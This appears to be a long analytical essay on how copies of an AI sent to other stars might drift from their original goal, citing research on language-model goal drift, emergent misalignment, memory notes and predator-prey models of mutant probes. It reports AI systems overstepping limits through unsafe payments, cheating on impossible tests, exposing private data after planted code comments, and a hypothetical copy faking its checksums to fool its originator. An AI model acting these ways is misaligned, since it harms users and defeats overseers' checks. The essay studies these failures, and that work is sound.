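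A computer using this method can act on an event only once it has established that no report with an earlier timestamp is still on its way. Suppose that on 1 January 2500 the copy photographs a rock on a collision course. The originator's report for that day won't arrive until March 2504, and the copy can't process its own photograph before then. If the copy also needs confirmation that the originator received the photograph, it has to wait 8.4 years in total.

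A simpler program could steer the probe out of the way without consulting the AI, which would share and process the manoeuvre later like any other event. But the more decisions the simpler program made, the more it would become an agent itself, with a state that no other probe had.

The delay grows with the size of the network, because every copy has to wait for news from the copy farthest from it. If the copies occupied all the stars within 20 light-years of the Sun, a copy near the Sun would have to wait about 20 years before acting on anything it saw, and a copy near the edge might have to wait almost 40. In a network that filled the galaxy, copies near the edge would wait up to about 100,000 years.

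Lamport also points out that if one computer fails, none of the others can continue, since they have no way to confirm that they have received all of its events. Schneider describes ways for the others to exclude a computer that has been silent too long. But if a silent probe has lost only its transmitter, it will keep running on its own, and its state will no longer match the others'.

Keeping the probes in lockstep would also waste most of the network's computing power. Each probe would have to process the observations of all the others and run the same computations, so a hundred billion probes would compute no more than one could alone.

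Some information is easier to share. Schneider notes that the order of two requests doesn't matter if they lead to the same result either way. This is true of adding planets to a catalogue, because a copy that hears about planet A before planet B ends up with the same list as a copy that hears about B first. Probes could therefore build a shared map without waiting for one another, and their versions would agree once all the reports had arrived. Decisions are harder, because whether a copy should claim a third star may depend on whether another copy has already claimed it.

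### The same program without the same state

Copies can keep the same program without waiting for signals from one another, because each can check its files against a stored checksum and repair any errors itself. But two active probes at different stars can share the same state only if they delay every decision by years or ignore their surroundings, and either would make them bad at mapping planets. The originator should therefore expect its copies' states to differ. The argument that exact duplicates must make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma would then no longer apply, and the copies would have to rely on being similar enough to predict one another.

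A deterministic program would still help the originator check on a copy. The copy could send home a full record of its inputs and a checksum of its current state. The originator could then run the same program on the same inputs and compare the checksums. A mismatch would reveal an error in the copy's computer, even if the copy hadn't noticed it. The test would be less reliable against a copy whose goal had changed, because such a copy could make up inputs, run the original program on them and send home the resulting checksum.

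## How could different experiences change what identical copies want?

Two probes at different stars will soon have different memories, even if their programs match bit for bit. They may also come to want different things, depending on how they store their goals. An AI that kept its goal of mapping planets separate from everything it learned would still have that goal whatever it experienced. Current AI systems don't separate the two this way, and a few remembered conversations can make two copies of the same model behave very differently.

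### Goals that contain the word "I"

Copies with agent-relative goals, such as their own survival, disagree before they have had any experiences. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible scores outcomes only by the state of the world. For an agent that wants to survive, the score also depends on which agent is doing the scoring. Even perfect copies of this second agent disagree, because each scores outcomes by its own survival. If only one of two copies can get the last spare part, each will prefer to get it itself, even though both run the same code.

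Forethought raises this problem for copied human minds. Running a copy of someone's brain on a computer would reproduce that person's goals in great detail, but human goals are partly agent-relative. Each copy would pursue its own happiness, so the copies could end up in conflict. For example, two copies of a devoted husband could both want to be with the same wife.

If a goal includes the word "I", each copy may take it to mean itself. An originator that writes the goal as a formula can avoid this by replacing "I" with a name or description that refers to the same thing at every star. This is harder if the AI is a trained neural network, which may have learned a meaning for "I" that nobody chose.

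Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested how much a model's idea of what it is affects its choices. They trained five freely downloadable models to identify with different things: their weights, the process currently running, their model family, their goal or their preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues that described what "I" referred to and what would end it, but contained no wishes. They then asked the models to approve or reject various changes. Models trained to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject deleting those weights, and models trained to identify with the running process became 52 points more likely to reject ending that process.

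The training also changed how the models regarded copies. Before training, they accepted an identical system as "me" in fewer than 1% of answers. Afterwards, models that identified with their goal did so in 80% of answers, those that identified with their weights in 70%, and those that identified with the running process in 0%. The goal-identified models approved their own shutdown 95% of the time if an identical copy would take over, compared with 47% for the untrained models.

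The models chose among written options in imaginary scenarios, so their choices may not predict what a model would do with real control over its hardware. But the results suggest that an originator should care what its copies identify with. A copy that identifies with its running process would regard every other probe as separate from itself from the start. One that identifies with its exact weights might at first regard the other probes as itself, then stop doing so once any of them had changed its weights by learning.

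### Fixed goals, changing beliefs

Now take a goal that doesn't refer to its holder, and an agent that keeps it strictly apart from its beliefs. Such an agent could rate each possible action *a* with a standard formula from decision theory:

value of *a* = Σ *P*(*s* | evidence) × *U*(*a*, *s*)

Here *s* is a way the world might be, *P* is how likely the agent thinks *s* is given the evidence, and *U* is how good the action's result would be in that case. The sum covers every possible *s*. New evidence changes *P* but not *U*.

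For example, suppose a copy has to choose which of two nearby stars to survey next. It thinks the first has a 60% chance of having five planets and the second a 40% chance, and that each otherwise has none. The expected number of planets is three for the first star and two for the second, so the copy picks the first. Then its telescope finds signs that a passing star has stripped the first system of its planets, and the copy lowers its estimate of the chance there to 20%. The expected number falls to one, so the copy switches to the second star.

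The originator would have made the same switch if it had seen the same evidence, so this is not value drift. Two copies of this kind can spend a thousand years doing entirely different things, but they would agree again about what to do if they pooled their evidence.

Forethought thinks it may be possible to build an AI with this clean separation, perhaps by giving it an explicit formula for its goal. But human intelligence is the only general intelligence we can study, and people seem to store their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. If future AI systems do the same, learning could alter their goals. Even an explicit formula has a weakness, because it has to describe the goal using some set of concepts.

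### When the concepts in a goal stop making sense

In 2006 the International Astronomical Union defined a planet in the Solar System as a body that orbits the Sun, is nearly round and has cleared its neighbourhood of other objects. A copy sent to map planets around another star would find none if it took this definition literally, because nothing there orbits the Sun. It would have to work out what the word was meant to cover. One copy might find two planet-sized bodies that circle each other, while another might find planet-sized bodies drifting between the stars. Each could sensibly revise its idea of a planet and end up looking for different things.

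De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls the general problem an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model of the world. If the agent defines its goal in those terms and then adopts a better model, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning. In his example, an agent that learned classical physics wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. It then switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in its model at all. The agent can't plan until it decides what its goal now means.

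A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own sensor readings, which stay the same whatever theory the agent believes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the designer cares about the world, not the readings that stand in for it. A probe that wanted its camera to register planets could meet that goal by holding a picture of a planet in front of the camera. The goal would also become agent-relative, since each copy would care about its own camera.

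De Blanc instead proposes translating the goal from the old model to the new one. He tests the idea on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions.

His method looks for the translation that makes the two models match as closely as possible. The agent should be able to take a position in one model, convert it to the other, predict there what a step would do and what it would see, and convert the answer back with as little error as possible. A computer search found this translation:

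| Position in the new model | Matching position in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

Each new position gets the score of the old position it matches, so the right end of the longer corridor scores 1 and everywhere else scores 0, as most people would expect.

The same table would give a less obvious answer if the agent had wanted to stand in position 3. The new position 4 would score 1 and the new position 3 only about a half, so the agent would go to position 4. That is right if it wanted to be one step from the right end, but wrong if it wanted to be two steps from the left. Those were the same place in the old corridor, so the original goal did not distinguish between them.

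De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It started from random guesses and settled on several different translations, and he reports the best from ten runs. Two copies that made the same discovery could therefore settle on different translations and end up with different goals, unless they used the same random numbers or searched long enough to find the best answer.

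After all this, copies with a goal such as mapping planets might have only small disagreements about borderline cases. The danger is greater for goals that depend on ideas nobody has defined precisely, like "harm" or "consent", because two reasonable translations could differ greatly.

### When goals and skills share the same weights

In a neural network, the weights that produce a skill may also help produce the goal. If a copy keeps training itself at its new star to mine better, the training adjusts whichever weights improve its mining, and those adjustments could also change its interest in planets.

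Training language models on a narrow task has unexpectedly changed their behavior on unrelated ones. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes without warning the user. The trained model then gave malicious answers, such as recommending that AI enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no such answers. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the effect disappeared. The code was just as insecure, so the model seems to have learned from the apparent intent behind it.

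Training can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the data. Later in 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists and trained a second model on them. The second model then named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. The preference generally transferred only if both models had started from the same or very similar weights. Copies of one originator would meet that condition, so a copy trained on data from another copy might pick up that copy's preferences.

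Error correction does nothing about changes like these. One step of ordinary training replaces the weights *w* with

*w*′ = *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*, experience)

where *L* measures how badly the network did on its recent experience, ∇*L* is the direction in which changing the weights would make it do worse, and *η* sets the size of the step. Two copies that start with the same *w* and have different experiences get different values of *w*′, even if both do the subtraction perfectly. No bit has flipped, so there is no error to find. If the copy stores five duplicates of its weights, it has to update all five, and from then on the majority vote protects the new weights as carefully as it used to protect the old ones.

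The copy could also keep the file it launched with and check it every day. That would prove the old goal was still in storage, but not that the copy was still pursuing it.

### How long is a four-year delay?

A message from the originator takes 4.2 years to reach the nearest copy, and the copy may do a lot of thinking in that time. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a mind structured like the brain but running on electronic circuits could think about a million times faster than a person, experiencing a year roughly every thirty seconds. At that speed, 4.2 years would feel like 4.2 million, and the copy would wait 8.4 million subjective years for a reply to a question.

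According to the post, whether separated groups drift apart depends on how long a message takes compared with how long a thought takes. The post uses a thousandth of a second, about the fastest a brain cell can fire, as the basic unit of thought. When messengers took months to cross a continent, the delay was more than a billion units. New ideas appeared in each place faster than they could spread to the others, so cultures split and dialects became separate languages. A signal now crosses the world in a few hundred units, and the post suggests that cultures have begun to converge again.

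By this measure, the stars are very far apart. A delay of 4.2 years is about 10¹¹ units for a copy that thinks at human speed, which is a hundred times the post's figure for the age of messengers, and about 10¹⁷ for a copy that thinks a million times faster. According to the post, the Indo-European languages took five or six thousand years to diverge from a common ancestor. The faster copy would experience about 750 times that span before it heard anything from home.

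The comparison with human cultures may exaggerate the danger, though. Languages change partly because children learn them imperfectly from their parents, and a single long-lived mind has no children to teach. Several readers of *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* also objected that the post treats AI as if it were as impatient as humans, when an AI whose goal required waiting could wait. One of them pointed out that an electronic mind could slow itself down until the trip to Alpha Centauri seemed acceptably short.

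Thinking faster doesn't let a copy gather observations any faster. If a planet takes 400 days to orbit its star, the copy must wait 400 days to observe a full orbit, however quickly it thinks. Speed would therefore do little to increase drift caused by new facts. It would matter much more if drift came from the copy's own reasoning or from training itself on its own conclusions, because a fast copy could do the equivalent of millions of years of either between messages. An originator worried about this could limit how much its copies think as well as how long they operate.

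### Goal drift in a simulated stock market

Researchers can't observe an AI for a million years, but they have measured how well language models keep to a goal over tens of thousands of words. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated investment fund. They used the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, to give each model the goal of either maximizing profits or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The models then received news articles and emails that pressured them towards the other goal without ordering them to switch. The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1 by how much less a model invested in companies that fit its assigned goal than it did without this pressure.

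When the prompt simply stated the goal, models told to pursue profit scored from 0.51 to 0.93, and models told to cut emissions scored from 0.25 to 0.37. A more forceful prompt that told the model to ignore everything else greatly reduced the drift.

A second test is closer to a probe's situation, because a probe has to spend years mining and building before it can map anything. The models' real goal was to cut emissions, but they first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. The longer they pursued profit, the worse they were at switching to the real goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of the first phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even when the first phase lasted 64 rounds, though in the hardest cases it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones.

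The researchers looked for the cause of the drift by changing the models' records. Filling the first phase with a single repeated token caused little drift, so the length of the record was not the main cause. Replacing the models' past actions with random text caused more drift. The researchers concluded that the models were continuing the pattern of their earlier behaviour, but called the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

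Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of them kept to the profit goal through 30 rounds of pressure with almost no drift. The researchers then had the models continue from the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Several of them continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the stock-market tests. The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where most models returned to the assigned goal.

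A record of past behaviour can also make a model keep pursuing an old goal. In another of Menon and colleagues' tests, each model pursued profit for 15 rounds, then the researchers rewrote its system prompt to make emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on maximizing profit. This persistence is not clearly reassuring for an originator that wants its goal to last, because the models were following their past behaviour instead of their current instructions.

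The direction of drift can depend on what the model learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule to follow through 12 programming tasks and planted arguments against it in the code comments. GPT-5 mini at first obeyed a rule that put efficiency ahead of security, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in every run. It rarely broke the rule when security came first. Grok Code Fast 1 became less cautious about privacy, and exposed users' private data after reading comments about how useful the data was.

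This suggests that a goal the originator adds as an instruction may weaken if the model's weights incline it towards something else. Copies with the same weights would share the same tendencies, but they might drift from the goal at different times, depending on what they encountered. The test was limited because the programs were small and the rules somewhat artificial.

### Same weights, different memories

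The closest thing to an experiment on identical copies is running one model twice with different memories. Long conversations alone can change how a model behaves. In 2024, Kenneth Li and colleagues assigned characters to pairs of chatbots, had them talk to each other, and found that they drifted noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds.

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society that included one agent with an authoritarian character. The researchers swapped this agent's memories with those of an ordinary one but left their assigned characters unchanged. Both agents then scored between the ordinary agents and the original authoritarian on a set of personality tests. The swapped memories had changed their measured personalities without replacing their original characters.

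Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in *The Memory Trap*. They had models do harmless chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When a model asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. The model then wrote a note for its future use. In a new session, the researchers gave it that note and a simulated task with much higher stakes, such as a large payment to an unverified account.

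Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions less than 1% of the time. With one, Sonnet took them 66% to 81% of the time and Opus 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. The chores had all involved computer code, but the notes had just as strong an effect on everyday matters.

Different memories could also push the same model in opposite directions. In some sessions, the user had described a painful event and asked for kindness. In others, the user had suffered because someone approved bad work, and wanted strict criticism. The researchers later asked the models to judge pairs of poems and told them which one the user had written. After the request for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's poem 55% of the time when it was the weaker one, up from 21%. After the request for strictness, Opus 4.7 preferred the user's poem only 24% of the time when it was the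 stronger one, down from 55%. It also claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

Part of the problem came from how the models wrote their notes. The researchers rated 93% of the notes about confirmation as giving broader permission than the user had. But unsafe actions still rose to between 10% and 60% when a complete transcript replaced the note, because the models inferred a general rule from an accurate record of one small favour.

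This may not be value drift, because a model that thinks its user never wants to be asked may still be trying to do what the user wants and be wrong about what that is. In the formula above, *P* has changed but *U* has not. Another group of notes is less clear. When users asked the model to prioritize speed on one task, only 32 of the 575 resulting notes tied the request to that task, and most recorded speed as a lasting goal. A later session that starts from such a note has a new aim and can't tell that it came from a request about one task.

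Probes that passed notes down to their copies would run this risk in every generation. If each copy made its parent's notes slightly more general, permission to skip one safety check during an emergency could eventually become a rule against safety checks. Nobody has tested this over many generations.

### Would a future probe do the same?

All these systems received their goals as text, in tests that lasted hours at most. An originator able to build starships would presumably use better designs. Arike and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to goals a model acquires in training. Betley's experiment did change a model through training, but the researchers deliberately chose examples of bad behaviour, and a probe might never encounter anything like them.

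The evidence so far is mixed on whether more capable systems drift less. Newer models resisted the pressure in the stock market far better than older ones, but some stronger models did worse in Liang and colleagues' tests. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated on 74% of a set of impossible programming tasks after writing notes while correcting out-of-date software tests, up from 29% without the notes. Claude Fable 5 was barely affected by its own notes.

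The experiments show that two systems with the same weights can behave in opposite ways because of ordinary events in their pasts, without damage, an attacker or a copying error. An originator couldn't use these results to estimate what share of its copies would drift in 10,000 years.

### Three tests for drift

Forethought suggests three signs that a better-informed version of an AI has drifted from the original, and hasn't just responded sensibly to new facts.

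- **It contradicts the original goal in plain terms.** Any sensible listener who heard the original's values and the copy's wishes would see that they conflict. If the originator wanted planets left intact and the copy wants to dismantle them, nobody needs to know much about the copy's star to see the problem.
- **The original would reject it after hearing a fair summary.** Suppose a copy stops looking for planets and maps simulated ones instead, because it can produce them faster. It may have an elaborate argument for this. If a less-informed version heard an accurate account and was confident that the copy had broken a rule it never wanted broken, that would count as drift.
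- **Its conclusion depends on something irrelevant.** If several duplicates hear the same facts and arguments in different orders and reach different conclusions, the order has affected their judgement. By their own standards, it shouldn't have.

The star survey passes all three tests. The copy still wanted planets, the originator would have approved of the switch, and the order of the telescope readings made no difference. The models that graded poems fail the third, because which poem is better doesn't depend on a user's old exam results or dead pet.

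The first test can miss changes because many goals are too vague to be plainly contradicted. The second test depends on an honest summary, but a drifted copy would have every reason to write a flattering one. That test can also raise false alarms if the original mistakes a surprising discovery for a broken rule. The third test misses any change that happens in every duplicate regardless of order, as expected if they all share the same flaw.

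The test can also flag disagreements that aren't drift. Suppose one copy found a pair of planets circling each other and another found planets without a sun. Each might have adopted the other's definition of a planet if they had been sent to each other's destinations. Their lists of planets depend on what each happened to see first, so the copies fail the test. But the originator never decided what counted as a planet in such cases, and it might accept either list.

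## What happens to the rest if one copy changes?

If one copy stops mapping planets, the originator may lose only one star, or the copy may found a lineage that takes over most of the galaxy. A takeover requires the copy's descendants to inherit the change and either multiply faster than the unchanged copies or defeat them.

### When a change stays local

A copy might come to care only about growth because of something in its notes. If it loads its offspring from the file it launched with and gives them empty notes, they start out as mappers, and the originator loses only one star. But the copy has the same reason to protect its new goal that the originator had to protect the old one, so it will probably pass on the notes if it can.

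If the change is inherited but doesn't affect how fast the probes multiply, the number of probes that inherit it depends on when it happens. When the number of probes doubles every generation, a copy that changes in the 10th generation is one of about a thousand, and its descendants will make up about 100 million of the final 100 billion probes. A copy that changes in the 30th generation is one of about a billion and will have only about a hundred descendants.

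Changes that speed up replication are more dangerous. A copy that only wants to grow doesn't need telescopes, so it can use the material to build more probes. Suppose there is one changed probe for every million faithful ones, and its kind multiplies faster by a fraction *s* in each generation. After *n* generations, the number of changed probes for each faithful one is

(1 + *s*)ⁿ / 1,000,000

| Advantage per generation (*s*) | Generations until changed probes are half the total |
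|---|---|
| 10% | 145 |
| 1% | 1,400 |
| 0.1% | 14,000 |

If probes filled the galaxy in 37 doublings, a 1% advantage would hardly matter, because still only about 1.4 probes per million would be changed. Over the 3,250 generations Hart's frontier would need, the same advantage would produce about 100 million changed probes for every faithful one. This assumes all probes compete for the same material the whole time, which probes spread across a galaxy would not do.

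Even if copies drift towards new goals at random, the goals that lead to more replication will become more common. A copy that stays put to compute prime numbers will have no descendants, while one that tries to fill the galaxy with probes may have billions. The originator therefore has most to fear from the few changes that happen to make a probe better at spreading.

### Probes that eat probes

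A changed copy could also grow by consuming other probes, which contain refined metal and finished computer chips that it would otherwise have to make. According to Wiley, Chyba and Hand suggested in 2005 that such predators would slow the spread of probes through the galaxy. A food web might develop, with probes chasing and consuming one another in one part of the galaxy instead of exploring the rest. Sagan and Newman had argued that prudent civilisations would never build self-replicating probes, but Chyba and Hand's argument applies even if somebody does. They offered it as a possibility and doubted that anyone could choose the numbers for a predator-prey model with much confidence.

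Wiley replied that predators have to catch their prey. Predators on Earth can do this because their prey stop to eat and sleep, and don't spend their lives running away from a single point. Probes at the frontier travel outward as fast as they can. A predator can't easily attack a probe that is moving between stars at a tenth of the speed of light, so it has to catch the probe while it is building offspring. But the predator also has to stop and replicate, so it doesn't get any closer to the probes it is chasing.

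For example, suppose the originator is at the centre of a galaxy 100,000 light-years across and its frontier advances at 5% of the speed of light, including stops. A predator appears 10,000 light-years to the east 200,000 years after the first launch. The faithful probes reach the western edge of the galaxy 1 million years after that launch, and predators moving at the same speed arrive 400,000 years later. The faithful probes at that edge can map planets in the meantime, but they can't escape the predators by expanding further into the galaxy. Wiley accepts that perfectly lethal predators would eventually wipe out defenceless prey, but sees no reason to assume that probes would be defenceless.

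Predators could still block the way to some stars. Wiley calls the unexplored region behind them a "predator shadow". He thinks enough separate outbreaks could completely surround the faithful probes, but doubts that mutations would be common enough for this. He also points out that other civilisations' probes could explore the shadows, though the originator's own map would still be incomplete.

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, modelled what happens if some copies change and begin to prey on the rest. He linked the stars into a network, gave each star its own populations of predators and prey, and let both move along the links. The prey persisted, so Forgan concluded that predators could not explain why we see no probes. This is fairly good news for the originator, since the prey are the copies that still do what it built them to do.

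### When mutants can mine too

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, argue that Forgan's predators have an unrealistic weakness. Leaving aside travel between stars, his model is close to a standard one from ecology. If *x* is the number of original probes and *y* the number of mutants, then

d*x*/d*t* = *αx* − *βxy*

d*y*/d*t* = *δxy* − *γy*

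The originals multiply at rate *α*, and mutants eat them at a rate set by *β*. The mutants gain from each meal at a rate set by *δ* and break down at rate *γ*. When mutants become common, they eat most of the originals and then starve, which lets the originals recover, and the cycle repeats endlessly.

The mutants starve because the equations give them nothing else to eat. This makes sense for foxes, which can't live on grass when the rabbits run out. But a mutant probe is descended from machines that could mine asteroids, and it would have to lose that ability to depend entirely on other probes. Chen and colleagues therefore add a term *Ay* for the mutants' growth on ordinary resources. They also add a term *Bx* for originals that turn into mutants:

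d*x*/d*t* = *αx* − *βxy* − *Bx*

d*y*/d*t* = *δxy* − *γy* + *Ay* + *Bx*

In the main example, *α* = 1, *β* = 0.5, *γ* = 0.2, *δ* = 0.1, *A* = 0.95 and *B* = 0.01, in arbitrary units. Even with no originals to eat, the mutants multiply at a rate of *A* − *γ*, or 0.75. The originals decline whenever the number of mutants, *y*, is greater than (*α* − *B*)/*β*, which is 1.98. The mutants soon pass that number and keep growing, so the originals die out. The same happens if *B* is zero and the mutation occurs only once.

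In this example, the mutants multiply at a rate of only 0.75 on ordinary resources alone, while the originals would multiply at a rate of 1 if there were no mutants. The mutants still win because they destroy their competitors. A changed lineage can therefore take over without being better at mining, building or travelling, as long as it is better at fighting.

The total number of probes can drop during the takeover, because in this example the mutants eat five originals for every mutant they add. Once the originals are nearly gone, the number of mutants grows exponentially, and the total grows with it. Chen and colleagues conclude that mutation doesn't help explain why we see no alien probes. They also expect the takeover to repeat, as the mutants produce mutants of their own. The galaxy could still fill up with probes, which would make the mission a success if judged by the number of stars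 reached. But by then the probes could have been replaced several times, and it's possible that none of them would still map planets.

The mutants' values in this model haven't necessarily drifted, though. Chen and colleagues imagine that the originals recognise one another, and that a copying error breaks this ability in the mutants, which then treat other probes as raw material. Such a mutant could still aim to map planets. The takeover would destroy many probes, but the goal would be lost only if the winning lineage had also abandoned it.

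### The missing distances

Chen and colleagues' model does not include distance. In the term *βxy*, every mutant can reach every original, like foxes and rabbits in a single field. With the values above, two mutants are enough to make the originals decline, whether there are a hundred originals or 100 billion scattered across the galaxy. The units are arbitrary, so "two" could stand for two million, but the threshold doesn't rise with the number of originals.

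The model therefore doesn't refute Wiley's argument, which is entirely about distance. It better describes what happens at one star, or among a few close neighbours, once mutants arrive. The originals at the western edge would still have their 400,000 years. The model also leaves out the defender's advantage, which might let a faithful copy with a star's worth of factories hold out much longer.

But allowing mutants to mine weakens Wiley's case in one respect. His predator shadows are empty because the predators turn back to hunt instead of exploring. Mutants that can live on ordinary resources don't need to turn back, so they can fill the shadows themselves, and any lineage that replaces them will start from there.

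Experiments with simpler replicators also suggest that distance matters. In *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021) started a computer simulation with a hand-designed program that copied other programs, with a small chance of an error each time. Short parasites appeared almost immediately and spread because they took less time to copy. Such parasites would drive the replicators to extinction if everything mixed freely, but walls or distance between groups can prevent this. The replicators also evolved defences, becoming shorter and slowing the copying process in a way that reduced the parasites' advantage.

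These programs had far less error correction than a probe could carry, so we can infer little from them about how often parasites would arise among probes.

### Should a mutant switch itself off?

Tipler wanted engineers to make sure that any mutant copy would fail before it started working. Chen and colleagues consider, but advise against, a similar "kill code" that would stop a new probe from gathering resources if it differed too much from the original design.

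They worry that a kill code would link a probe's ability to recognise its relatives with its ability to gather resources. One mutation might then damage both and produce a mutant that can eat only other probes. In the equations, *A* would be zero, and the population would either rise and fall in cycles again or settle at a fixed size. Without a kill code, a predator could probably still mine, so it would replace the originals and multiply exponentially. Chen and colleagues describe this as "the wanted behavior" for self-replicating probes.

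That advice suits someone who wants as many probes as possible and doesn't care what they do. An originator with a goal would often prefer the outcome that Chen and colleagues want to avoid. In one of their examples, the mutants can't mine, and they break down very quickly (*A* = 0 and *γ* = 5,000). The population stops growing at about 47,600 originals and two mutants, so nearly all of it is faithful. In the main example, the population grows without limit, but none of the probes are faithful.

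Linking the two abilities is still a concern, but a parent could avoid the link by checking each offspring before launch with equipment unconnected to the offspring's mining or recognition systems. A kill code could also switch off healthy probes by mistake. If every copy had the same faulty kill code, one unexpected event could end the whole expansion.

### A race to the frontier

Changed copies could outcompete the rest without attacking them, by reaching empty stars first. Hanson argues in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) that a long enough race would leave the frontier to whoever colonises fastest. He assumes that colonists' values are varied or changeable enough, that each colony can act on its own values, and that a star belongs to whoever arrives first.

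Let *x* be the distance between one colony and the next, and *T* the time between them. Let *G* be the average number of successful new colonies that each colony founds. At the frontier, selection favours the strategy with the highest speed:

maximise *x*/*T*, subject to *G* ≥ 1

If *G* were well above 1, some colonists could accept fewer surviving offspring in exchange for faster ships, and their descendants would pull ahead. The process stops when only one of the ships launched from each star survives to found a colony. A colony might launch a thousand ships and lose 999 of them, because a slower, safer approach would leave it behind. Colonists who used their resources for anything else would disappear from the frontier. Those who fell behind would hurry to catch up.

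In space, a small difference in speed compounds more slowly than a difference in growth rate does among probes at one star. Treat the galaxy as a flat disc and suppose a changed lineage appears at the frontier, at a distance *r*₀ from the centre, and travels faster than the others by a fraction *s*. It can keep level with the frontier and use its extra speed to spread sideways. By the time the frontier is at distance *R*, the lineage holds a share of it equal to

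(1/π) × √((1 + *s*)² − 1) × ln(*R*/*r*₀)

If a changed copy appears 1,000 light-years from the origin and its descendants spread 1% faster than the other copies, they will hold about 18% of the frontier when it reaches 50,000 light-years. With a 10% advantage, they would hold about 57%.

Others have argued online that a lineage with a goal besides speed can expand almost as fast as one without. They imagine a race between colonists who want to create happy lives and others who only want to expand. Both groups need an AI, star charts and a huge library of technical knowledge. Instructions to create happy lives later might add a billionth to the first group's stored data and slow its ship by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, that group would fall behind by about a hundredth of a light-year. Differences in the distances between stars, or a few collisions with dust, would affect the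 race far more.

In this plan, the colonists expand at nearly full speed until there are no unclaimed stars left, and only then start creating happy lives. If the supply of stars were infinite, even a difference of one trillionth would eventually decide the race, but the race has to end because the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies out of reach. One objection was that the plan takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Its defenders answered that programming a probe to be patient is easier than finding a patient human.

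By the formula above, a lineage with an advantage of one trillionth would hold only about two millionths of the frontier at the edge of the galaxy. The argument therefore seems right about goals that can be postponed. A mapper could launch its offspring first, build telescopes afterwards, and lose very little speed. Goals that forbid something useful are a greater disadvantage. If the originator wanted planets left intact and its rivals took them apart to build launchers, its copies could fall much further behind.

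Delay also makes it easier for a copy to lose the goal undetected, because the goal hardly affects what a copy does while the race lasts. A copy that has lost it travels just as fast and builds the same ships, so selection won't weed it out and its neighbours won't notice the change.

The two sides therefore disagree partly about how much colonists' values will vary. Hanson's result needs variation, but in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, a mailing-list message from April 1998, he wrote that it was "not clear how much mutation" such colonisers would have. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he says that the mix of colonists' goals depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. *Space races* adds that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection acts over many generations. If probes fly directly to distant targets, there are few generations and much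 less selection.

### Blind or guided evolution

Selection among AIs might not resemble selection among animals. In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition would favour selfish behaviour in AIs, as it has in living things. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that this depends on who does the selecting. Wolves evolved without guidance, but people bred dogs to be friendly and obedient. As long as people choose which AIs to copy, they can select for the same traits. Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs reproducing without supervision could become dangerous in the way Hendrycks describes.

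*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their own successors. In this model, a single generation can change almost everything about a program, and no lineage ever returns to an earlier program. Mutations in DNA, by contrast, are random, usually small and roughly reversible. Humans in the model decide how much computing power each program's successors receive, and Harris treats this as the program's fitness.

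In this model, a lineage's fate depends on its average growth rate over the long run, so a copy that multiplies quickly at first won't necessarily take over if it is bad at designing successors. Suppose one lineage triples every generation for ten generations, then designs worse successors and grows by only 50% each generation, while another doubles every generation throughout. After ten generations the first is 58 times as large, but the second overtakes it in the 25th generation, and the first lineage's share then shrinks towards zero.

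Harris finds that fitness doesn't have to rise, because a program can keep designing successors worse than itself. But fitness approaches the highest level the lineages can reach if it has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of founding a line of descendants just like itself. Exact copying therefore helps selection by letting a successful design last. If an originator gives its probes excellent copying machinery, any changed lineage that does well inherits that machinery too.

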